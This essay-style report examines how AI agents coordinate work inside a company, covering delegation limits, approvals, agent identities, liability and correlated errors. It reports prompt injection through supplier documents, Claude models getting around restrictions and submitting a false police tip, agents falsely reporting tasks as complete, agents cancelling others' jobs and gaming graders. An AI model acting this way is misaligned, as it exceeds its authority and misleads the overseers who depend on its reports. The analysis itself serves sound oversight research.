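Recording is useful, but agents in 2026 still missed much of what the recordings contained. Those cases were also easier than the planner's suspicion, because somebody had said the important thing aloud or put it in a document. *AI Could Uncover the Hidden Ways People Work Together* (McDowell, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers won $100,000 to build a "large coordination model" that would learn less explicit patterns from workplace data. It would predict events at work much as a language model predicts words. If it works, it might learn that the planner always phones a certain supplier before confirming a date, but it would still have to infer the reason.

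Collecting this information would reduce employees' privacy, because records detailed enough to reveal the planner's habits also reveal illnesses, job applications and complaints about the boss. Agents with access to the records may disclose these details. When Wang and colleagues gave agents sensitive information with a vague request such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 73 percent of cases and a DeepSeek model in 50 percent. Explicit restrictions reduced this to under 15 percent. Wang and colleagues also cite a real case in which Slack's AI feature exposed messages from private channels. Employees who expect such leaks can move their frank conversations to places the company doesn't record, and the records would then miss some of the knowledge they were supposed to capture.

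## Who an agent acts for, what it may do and who answers for it

Agents with perfect information could still fail to coordinate the manufacturer's departments. Suppose they all know that the radio chips for the French order will arrive late. The company can buy replacement chips at a higher price, take chips reserved for a German order, or deliver two weeks late. Production wants to buy, finance wants to wait, and the German sales team wants to keep its chips. More data won't settle this, because each department may be right about its own costs. Somebody must have the authority to spend the extra money, put one order ahead of another, or overrule a department.

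In Coase's account, firms save money by replacing bargains with instructions. That works only if the recipient can tell that the sender had the authority to give the instruction. Employees learn this from job titles, signatures and years of working together. An AI purchasing agent that receives only the message "order 20,000 chips" also needs to know who its principal is (the person or body it acts for) and what that principal has allowed.

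### A purchase through three agents

Suppose the head of production decides to buy replacement chips and lets a planning agent spend up to €50,000, including air freight. The planning agent passes the job to a purchasing agent, which sets aside €8,000 for freight and asks a sourcing agent to order the chips for at most €42,000. Five things have to accompany the request.

| | Planning agent | Purchasing agent | Sourcing agent |
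|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Acts for the head of production | Has the same principal, through the planning agent | Has the same principal, through both other agents |
| Permission | May buy radio chips and freight | May do so from approved suppliers | May order one type of chip from two named suppliers |
| Spending limit | €50,000 | €50,000 | €42,000 |
| Approval | Asks above the limit | Asks above the limit | Asks above the limit, or if the order can't be cancelled |
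| Record | The shortage and the request | The suppliers considered and the division of the budget | The quotes and the order |

Limits need care when one agent delegates to several others. If an agent has a limit of B, has already committed s, and gives limits of b₁ to bₙ to n other agents, the total stays within its authority only if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − s

If the purchasing agent gave each of three sourcing agents a €42,000 limit, they could together order €126,000 worth of chips without any of them exceeding it. The company's software therefore has to reserve the money when an agent delegates, or check every order against one shared budget.

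Suppose the best quote for the chips is €46,000 and freight costs €6,500. The total of €52,500 is more than any of the agents may spend, so the request goes back up to the head of production, or to the finance director if the head of production can't approve that much. Whoever decides needs to see the quote, the freight price and what happens to the French order without the chips. The approval should apply only to this purchase at this price. Otherwise an agent could treat it as permission to spend €52,500 on something else.

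The record matters most when something goes wrong. If the company ends up with 20,000 chips it can't use, it needs to find out whether the head of production asked for the wrong chip, the purchasing agent left out a condition, or the sourcing agent misread a quote. Wang and colleagues found that short summaries often drop the conditions attached to information, so passing a spending limit from agent to agent only as a sentence in a message would be risky. Ordinary software should enforce the limit even if every agent in the chain leaves it out.

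### A framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, describes in more detail what such a chain needs. By its definition, a delegator splits up a job and also transfers authority and responsibility, sets boundaries and makes its intent clear. The framework covers people delegating to agents, agents delegating to other agents, and agents delegating to people.

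Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how much control it needs. Three matter especially for the chip order: how serious a failure would be, whether the company could undo it, and how easily someone could check the result. A draft letter to a supplier is harmless and reversible, so an agent can have standing permission to write one. For high-stakes work, such as a large order that the company can't cancel, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when an agent needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, and would require a person's approval where appropriate.

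They also want the delegator to decide how it will check a piece of work before handing it over, and to keep splitting any task it can't check until it can. For example, "find a good chip" is hard to check, so the delegator could instead ask for a chip that passes a given radio test, costs at most €2.10 and arrives by 20 October. This rule, which they call contract-first decomposition, suits purchasing well, but some decisions don't get easier to check when they are split. Choosing whether to disappoint the French retailer or the German one, for instance, remains a matter of judgment.

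Agents could bid for the resulting tasks. The winner's contract would set out how the delegator will monitor progress, what happens if the work fails a check, and what the winner receives if the delegator cancels. An agent's reputation would affect whether it gets the work and how closely the delegator monitors it. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build an excellent record by accepting only easy jobs, and suggest separate credentials for particular skills instead of one overall score.

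Monitoring becomes harder as the chain of delegation gets longer. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the job to C, A may have no contract with C and may be unable to see C's work. In the framework, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then has to check B's own work and whether B checked C properly. Permissions should narrow at every step, so that an attacker who takes over C can't use all of A's permissions. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel permissions along the whole chain.

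Responsibility runs back up the chain, so B answers to A for C's mistakes and can then try to recover its losses from C. Because a long chain can leave nobody clearly accountable, the framework includes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

That choice makes sense between companies, because an outside sourcing firm could promise to pay if its agent orders the wrong chips. But the manufacturer's own purchasing agent has no money, so if it accepted liability, the company would be recovering the loss from itself. Internal chains therefore need a person at each firebreak, or at least an employee the company has made responsible for the agent in advance.

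### How much can people approve?

In Suleyman's forecast, agents can ask for human input, but the time people spend giving it is still part of the work of coordination. Suppose the manufacturer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 2 percent of them need approval, and each approval takes five minutes. The 200 approvals would take almost 17 hours a day, or roughly the working hours of two full-time employees. If 20 percent of actions needed approval, the company would need about 21 employees working full time on approvals.

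Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them by habit. They also warn of what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has little real control but takes the blame. They propose letting routine work proceed without interruption and requiring a written justification or a manual decision from the person when the system is uncertain.

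People may also lose the ability to supervise agents over time. A buyer who has not negotiated a chip order for two years may no longer recognize a bad one, and junior employees may never learn to if agents handle all the simple orders. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that agents could do. This would preserve the ability to supervise but give up part of the savings from using agents.

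Their framework describes what a safe system would need. When they wrote in February, the common protocols lacked much of it. By their account, MCP let an agent use a tool fully or not at all, with no built-in way to limit it to certain actions, such as reading particular records. A2A let agents report a task as completed but had no standard place for proof that they had done it properly. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, came closer to the chip example. Its signed mandates state how much an agent may spend for its principal, which caps the possible loss. But AP2 didn't check the quality of what the agent bought or hold back payment until someone had checked it.

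To fill part of the gap, Tomašev and colleagues sketch a digital token that carries a permission and its restrictions. Each agent in the chain could add restrictions before passing the token on. They present the token as an illustration. *AESP* (2026), which proposes an economic protocol to keep people in final control of agents' spending, also describes their framework as conceptual, with its implementation left open. Tomašev and colleagues have no experiment showing that agents under such rules would make fewer mistakes or cost less to supervise.

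### Microsoft's agent identities

Some tools for managing agents' identities and access were already on sale in 2026. Microsoft's Entra service manages who can sign in to a company's systems and what they can reach, and Entra Agent ID extends this to agents. Microsoft describes it as an identity and security framework for agents that assist people, act autonomously or behave like users. It began as a preview that Microsoft warned might change substantially before release, and Microsoft says it is now generally available.

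An agent with its own identity doesn't have to borrow an employee's account. The manufacturer could give its purchasing agent access to supplier records but not payroll, and cancel the account when it retires the agent. Some older systems accept only user accounts. For these, Microsoft lets a company give the agent a second account, marked as belonging to an AI agent and permanently paired with the agent's main identity.

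Auditing agents is less straightforward. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach much of a company's data in Microsoft's cloud. In a technical answer for developers, Microsoft acknowledges that Graph's activity logs don't separate agents from other identities. An agent using its main identity appears as an application, and one using its second account appears as a user. To tell which entries came from agents, an administrator has to combine these logs with the sign-in records. An investigator who looks only at the activity log could mistake the purchasing agent's order for a person's.

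The same document recommends that most developers start with the developer tools for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents across a company. One command creates an agent's identity and sets up its permissions. This makes agents easier to register, but someone still has to decide what each one should be allowed to do.

Microsoft promises in its advertising that companies can manage agents' identities and access "just as you do for employees", and Satya Nadella has also proposed that companies treat agents like employees. The comparison works well for accounts, because both employees and agents need access when they start, should have only limited access while they work, and should lose it when they leave.

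But a company can also question and dismiss an employee, who may have to answer personally for fraud. An agent has nothing comparable to lose. An employee can also refuse a request that doesn't feel right. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so that each agent in a chain becomes "an unthinking router". The documented product helps with identity and access, but the advertising's comparison of agents to employees suggests a kind of responsibility that an account can't create. The comparison also suits Microsoft's plan to sell subscriptions for agents.

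### Instructions from outsiders

Permissions can fail even when the company has set them correctly. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into that material, hoping the agent will obey them. For example, a supplier's quotation could tell any purchasing agent to treat the supplier as approved. An employee would find this strange and perhaps call the supplier, but an agent may follow the instruction.

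The controls described so far might not detect a problem, because the agent's identity is genuine, the order is within its spending limit, and the record shows an authorized purchase. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which an outsider tricks a program with valid credentials into misusing them. The injected text can also spread if the agent copies it into messages to other agents.

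The harm depends on what the agent can reach. A sourcing agent that can only read quotes might report the wrong price. If the same agent can also open customer contracts, send emails and make payments, an outsider might get it to reveal confidential prices or pay a false invoice. The safest agent would have very little access, but a coordinating agent needs a lot. To work out that late chips will cause a penalty in France, it has to read both a supplier's email and a customer's contract.

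A company can reduce the risk by dividing the work between two agents. One reads the quotation and fills in the price, quantity and delivery date. The other decides whether to place the order without seeing the original text, so the injected sentence doesn't reach it. A useful remark from the supplier, such as a warning that the delivery date is optimistic, doesn't reach it either, and the company loses some of the information that made an agent better than a form. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several defences together, including filtering instructions before an agent reads them, running agents in closed environments, and giving each agent no more access than its task requires.

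### What Claude did on other people's websites

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its Claude models did so on real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

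In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this "persistence". Employers usually like persistence, because a purchasing agent that gave up at the first error message would be useless. But the agent has to distinguish an obstacle that its principal wants it to overcome, such as a supplier who doesn't answer, from a limit that somebody set on purpose. An agent that is only trying to finish its task can mistake a missing approval for a technical fault.

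The best-known case shows a different problem with authority. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had authorized Claude to act on web pages, but it had no right to authorize false tips on a police site. The same problem will arise whenever a manufacturer's purchasing agent acts on a supplier's or a customer's system, because the manufacturer can grant only permissions that it has.

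The police site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted the form.

Anthropic found most of the October cases by reviewing old transcripts, which record what a model read and did. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The operator of one affected web service contacted Anthropic. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot work out how often Claude behaves this way.

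More serious incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search did not include. Anthropic discovered that set only in August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR.

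Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, just under 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person reading one selected transcript a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. An organization run by agents would produce records on a similar scale, so agents would have to do most of the auditing. But an auditor that is a copy of the agent it checks may overlook the same things. The records of these incidents existed from the start, but nobody examined the relevant ones for more than six months after the January incident.

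After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools would reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo writes that the tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, but known cases are easier to block than new ones. Anthropic could also keep access off while it checked, because these were tests. A manufacturer that disconnected its purchasing agents from the internet would have to find people to do the buying. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

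### Liability and standards

If the sourcing agent orders the wrong chips, the supplier will expect the manufacturer to pay, and existing law usually supports the supplier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

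A company that lets agents act for it has good reason to expect to answer to outsiders for what the agents do. It is less clear how the company, the firm that sold it the agent and the laboratory that trained the model would divide the loss. That will depend largely on their contracts, and large software suppliers usually limit what they owe in theirs.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable when a defect injures people or damages their private property. It does not cover a manufacturer's financial loss on a bad chip order. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

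Standards bodies can't decide who pays, but courts may consider their standards when judging whether a company took reasonable care. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still at an early stage in its work on agent standards. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents and control their access, which would cover the first two rows of the chip order's table. Without an accepted standard, companies whose agents trade with each other have to agree by contract which agents can commit which company, and up to what amount.

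## How errors and neglected duties spread through a group of agents

Suppose launching the heating controller takes 30 handoffs, and in each one an agent passes on a piece of work and what the next agent must know about it. If each handoff is 95 percent reliable, all 30 succeed only 21 percent of the time, because 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21. At 99 percent reliability, all 30 succeed 74 percent of the time. The company can achieve that improvement without better agents by adding a checker that catches four in five errors, which cuts the share of handoffs that pass on a mistake from 5 percent to 1 percent.

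If each of n handoffs goes wrong with probability e, and the checker catches a share c of the errors, the chance that no error gets through is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

To keep 99 percent of its launches free of errors, a company could let through only about one error in every 3,000 handoffs. If its agents made errors in 5 percent of handoffs, the checker would have to catch 99.3 percent of those errors.

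The formula overstates the risk to real companies because it counts every error as fatal. A wrong postcode on a pallet may delay it by a day, and the carrier will probably notice the mistake. But the formula understates the risk if the checker is likely to miss the same errors that the agents are likely to make.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

The checker will often be another agent, perhaps one running on the same model. Suppose each handoff depends on a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the text on the box agrees with the engineering file. Two agents make the judgment separately, and a person correctly settles every disagreement. An error then gets through only if both agents make it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of this as

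p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table shows what happens when both agents are wrong 5 percent of the time.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Errors the second agent exposes | All 30 handoffs succeed | Questions for a person per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 95% | 93% | 2.9 |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 70% | 64% | 2.1 |
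| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 61% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 1 (identical) | 0% | 21% | 0 |

As the agents become more alike, people get fewer questions and more errors get through. A manager could easily take the silence for reliability.

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from tests by Gorbett and colleagues in which 15 openly available models judged whether claims were true. The researchers read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The figures are only illustrative here, because checks on contracts or packaging may be more or less correlated.

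In those tests, choosing a checker from another family helped less than the table suggests. Both models accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they did not. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

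Some developers hope to reduce errors by giving the same step to several agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes accepting the answer they agree on. If five agents each made unrelated errors 5 percent of the time, a majority would be wrong in only 0.12 percent of cases, and all 30 handoffs would succeed 97 percent of the time. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

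Letting the agents talk before they vote can reduce their independence further. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized each other's forecasts until the one correct minority view disappeared. In another case, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.

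A company can expose some shared errors with little effort by asking agents about both a claim and its opposite. If two agents both accept that the battery lasts at least a year and that it lasts less than a year, the company can prove they share an error without knowing the true figure. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It cannot reveal the rest, in which both models are wrong but consistent.

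Similar agents can also get in each other's way without making any factual mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one of which could complete six jobs and the other two. In some groups all nine agents saw the same random number, and in others each agent received its own. With two of the models, the share of choices going to each service was about the same in both kinds of group, but the groups with different numbers completed more jobs because their members did not all choose the same service at once. A manufacturer would have this problem if its agents all booked the same testing laboratory for the same morning.

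### Failures in older teams of agents

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven systems working on more than 200 tasks. A trace could run to 15,000 lines. Six experts read the traces without fixed categories and grouped the problems they saw into 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI model labelled further traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

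The systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. The shares below are percentages of all the failures Cemri and colleagues labelled, not of tasks, because one task can go wrong in several ways.

| Class of failure | Share | Commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system and its instructions | 41.8% | Repeating finished steps, disobeying the task description, not knowing when to stop |
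| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

Almost 12 percent of the failures came from agents going ahead on an unclear instruction without asking what it meant, while less than 2 percent came from ignoring what another agent told them or keeping useful information back.

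Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks from 25 to 34.4 percent. Letting the team repeat its work until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6 percent. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gains came from better organization, but most of the programs still failed.

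Those systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, which were long out of date by late 2026, and Cemri and colleagues tested different systems on different tasks, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Their argument that better models alone would not fix the problem has held up better. Cursor's improved system for rebuilding SQLite, for example, far outperformed its predecessor with the same models.

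### Newer agents take each other's word

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Most of the researchers work at Salesforce, which sells business software. Each agent had its own documents and permissions and acted for its own principal, in work such as legal drafting, customer service and contract negotiation.

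No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they did not reopen the document the numbers came from. One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Another wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, when a colleague it had never contacted had it. Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on whether their instructions named the documents a colleague had.

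Noticing a problem was also not enough to stop it. In one software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the release agent to stop, but it had no power to block the release, and the release agent shipped the package anyway. Checks worked when ordinary software enforced them, for example by comparing two results and stopping if they differed.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how often, and their automated labelling may have missed some failures. Not every run contained a false claim worth checking. Even so, people sometimes look up a colleague's figure when they doubt it, and it is striking that no agent did so in 2,500 runs.

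This trust is risky because agents sometimes report work they have not done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat service and control of files, and had twenty AI researchers, some with hostile intent, interact with them for two weeks. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The paper's eleven cases come from people looking for weaknesses, so they show what can happen in a live setting, but not how often.

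### Duties that belong to nobody

A group of agents can fail even when each one does its own part correctly, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the system. In the controller launch, engineering's file is accurate and marketing's box follows its instructions, but the two contradict each other about the battery. Somebody has to regard checking for such contradictions as their job.

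People in a group tend to leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do the same. The researchers gave a job to one agent, and then to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95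 percent target meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, and the budget covered only 14 treatments.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the strength of its model or from the team's behavior on another job.

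To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. In the runs they show for Mythos Preview, teams did all of this less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which could be due to chance. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weaker one for the news result.

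Srinivasan and colleagues tried adding reviewers, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was responsible for the whole system did not reliably close it either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked best.

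| Change to the team (sepsis task, average over models) | Gain in share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Safety document, written by the manager before splitting the job | 15.2 points |
| One safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points |

Together, the lead and the document brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model on the sepsis task and every model except Opus 4.6 on the news task. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

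The coders had some reason to stay within their assignments. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and Anthropic's incidents in October show the trouble agents cause when they go beyond them. Explicitly giving one agent the authority avoids this conflict without inviting the other eight to rewrite everything. But the company can only assign a duty it already knows about. It could appoint an agent to check the claims on the controller's box and still have nobody looking for the problem that arises when two countries share a warehouse.

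### When agents serve different people

The nine agents in that experiment had the same goal, but the manufacturer's departments don't, as their dispute over the late radio chips showed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a similar situation. It gave each user a separate agent, made all the agents draw on one limited resource, and compared the result with that of a single agent serving everybody. The table gives scores for teams whose members could message each other.

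| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar (% of urgent cases solved) | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

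The failures differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. Some agents that did act stopped or shrank others' jobs without asking. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A production department's agent might likewise raise the company's total output by cancelling finance's jobs, but it would have no right to cancel them.

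At the clinic, every slot was taken, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of cases as a single agent and 57 percent as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the single agent solved 97 percent and the team 93 percent. In 80 percent of the cases with several calls that Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the patient still got no appointment in time.

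Timing caused much of the trouble in the group bookings. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but when it ordered, the message was in its context window only about half to two-thirds of the time. The agents also invented claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to an AI judge whose judgments nobody had compared with those of humans.

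Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting. With a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users outperformed the single agent on the computing budget, but the largest teams still did not. For the software queue, telling Opus 5 agents the right order of priority was enough. At the clinic, giving every agent three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's. For group bookings, giving a lead agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference. When a program blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, against 46 percent when the researchers simply ran them again.

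These results are more encouraging for a company than for strangers whose agents meet on a booking site, because a company can appoint a lead and set priorities. But departments argue about those priorities. In the software queue, a single agent that saw every request ranked them almost perfectly from what the users wrote. If an agent ranked real departments' requests this way, the departments would soon learn to describe everything as urgent. The researchers designed each remedy for its own setting, and one that worked in one setting could be useless in another, as appointing a lead agent was for bookings.

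### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

If agents neither test each other's claims nor look beyond their own parts, somebody has to check their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this checking, not intelligence, will limit what an economy gets from AI. The cost of having agents do a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on the time of experienced people, who take years to train. The paper sorts work by these two costs.

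| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as reordering a standard chip | Runaway risk zone, such as a five-year supply plan |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone, such as repairing an old machine | Pure tacit zone, such as judging a supplier's character |

The examples are illustrations, but the zones are theirs, and the second zone in the top row is the one that worries them. Companies will use agents there because the savings come at once, while the mistakes appear later and partly hurt other people. Catalini and colleagues write the amount of agents' work that goes to the wrong ends as

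X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s the share of it that people can verify, and τ how well the agents' goals match people's intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks a day, people can verify 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. Then X is 40. If the agents' work doubles while people can still verify only 600 tasks, X rises to 140, which is three and a half times as much waste for twice the work.

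Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become rarer, because agents are taking over the routine work that trains junior employees. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Every correction the remaining experts make produces data that developers can use to automate them. In the resulting company, people set goals at the top, people verify and accept liability at the bottom, and agents do everything in between, including most of what middle managers do now.

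That is close to Suleyman's forecast, in which agents coordinate and people give input. The disagreement is about cost. Agents in such an institution would move work between departments, but the institution could still cost more or make more errors than one with human managers.

The argument is a theoretical model and does not measure how fast the cost of verification is changing. It holds only if checking continues to depend on human time. Automated tests remove that dependence wherever someone can specify exactly what a correct result looks like. Cursor could use SQLite's existing tests to grade each new version of its program for almost nothing. The manufacturer could write a rule once that compares the battery life on the box with the engineering file after every change. But such rules catch only the errors someone foresaw, and agents can learn to pass a test without doing the job, as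 Bakker's agents did when they exploited their grader.

AI reviewers can handle questions that no fixed rule covers, but they bring back the problem of shared mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" for this reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and using more capable versions did not remove them. AI reviewers may still catch many ordinary mistakes, as the approval step in ChatDev did, but people who check only the cases where the agents disagree will miss the errors the agents share.

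Sampling partly solves this problem. If 2 percent of the handoffs that agents agree on are wrong, a person who checks 150 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The sample can be the same size whether the agents make a thousand handoffs a day or a million. A company can therefore estimate how often its agents are wrong by checking a small sample, which makes Catalini and colleagues' bottleneck less severe for routine work than their model implies. But sampling does not correct the errors outside the sample, and it cannot be used to check a decision that the company makes only once, such as the price of the controller.

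### The comparison with people

Human organizations also lose information, neglect duties and conceal mistakes. For example, an employee who put the wrong battery life on the box may keep quiet about it until after the annual review. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, as a case of well-meaning people together causing a disaster.

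None of the experiments compared agents with human teams. Srinivasan and Paliskara and their colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent, but a company can't have one person do the work of all its departments. A team of agents that catches fewer sepsis cases than one agent might still catch more than an overworked hospital committee. The studies weaken the assumption that agents that behave well individually will also behave well as a group, but they don't show whether agents or people coordinate worse.

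People have an advantage over agents in catching errors. A lawyer, an engineer and a buyer have had different training and different bad experiences, so one of them is likely to notice what the others miss. But a company can correct all its agents at once, although a mistaken instruction would reach them just as quickly. The three instructions that raised the clinic's success rate to 95 percent reached every agent immediately, whereas a real clinic would have had to train its receptionists and keep reminding them.

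## What tests of agents on company work show

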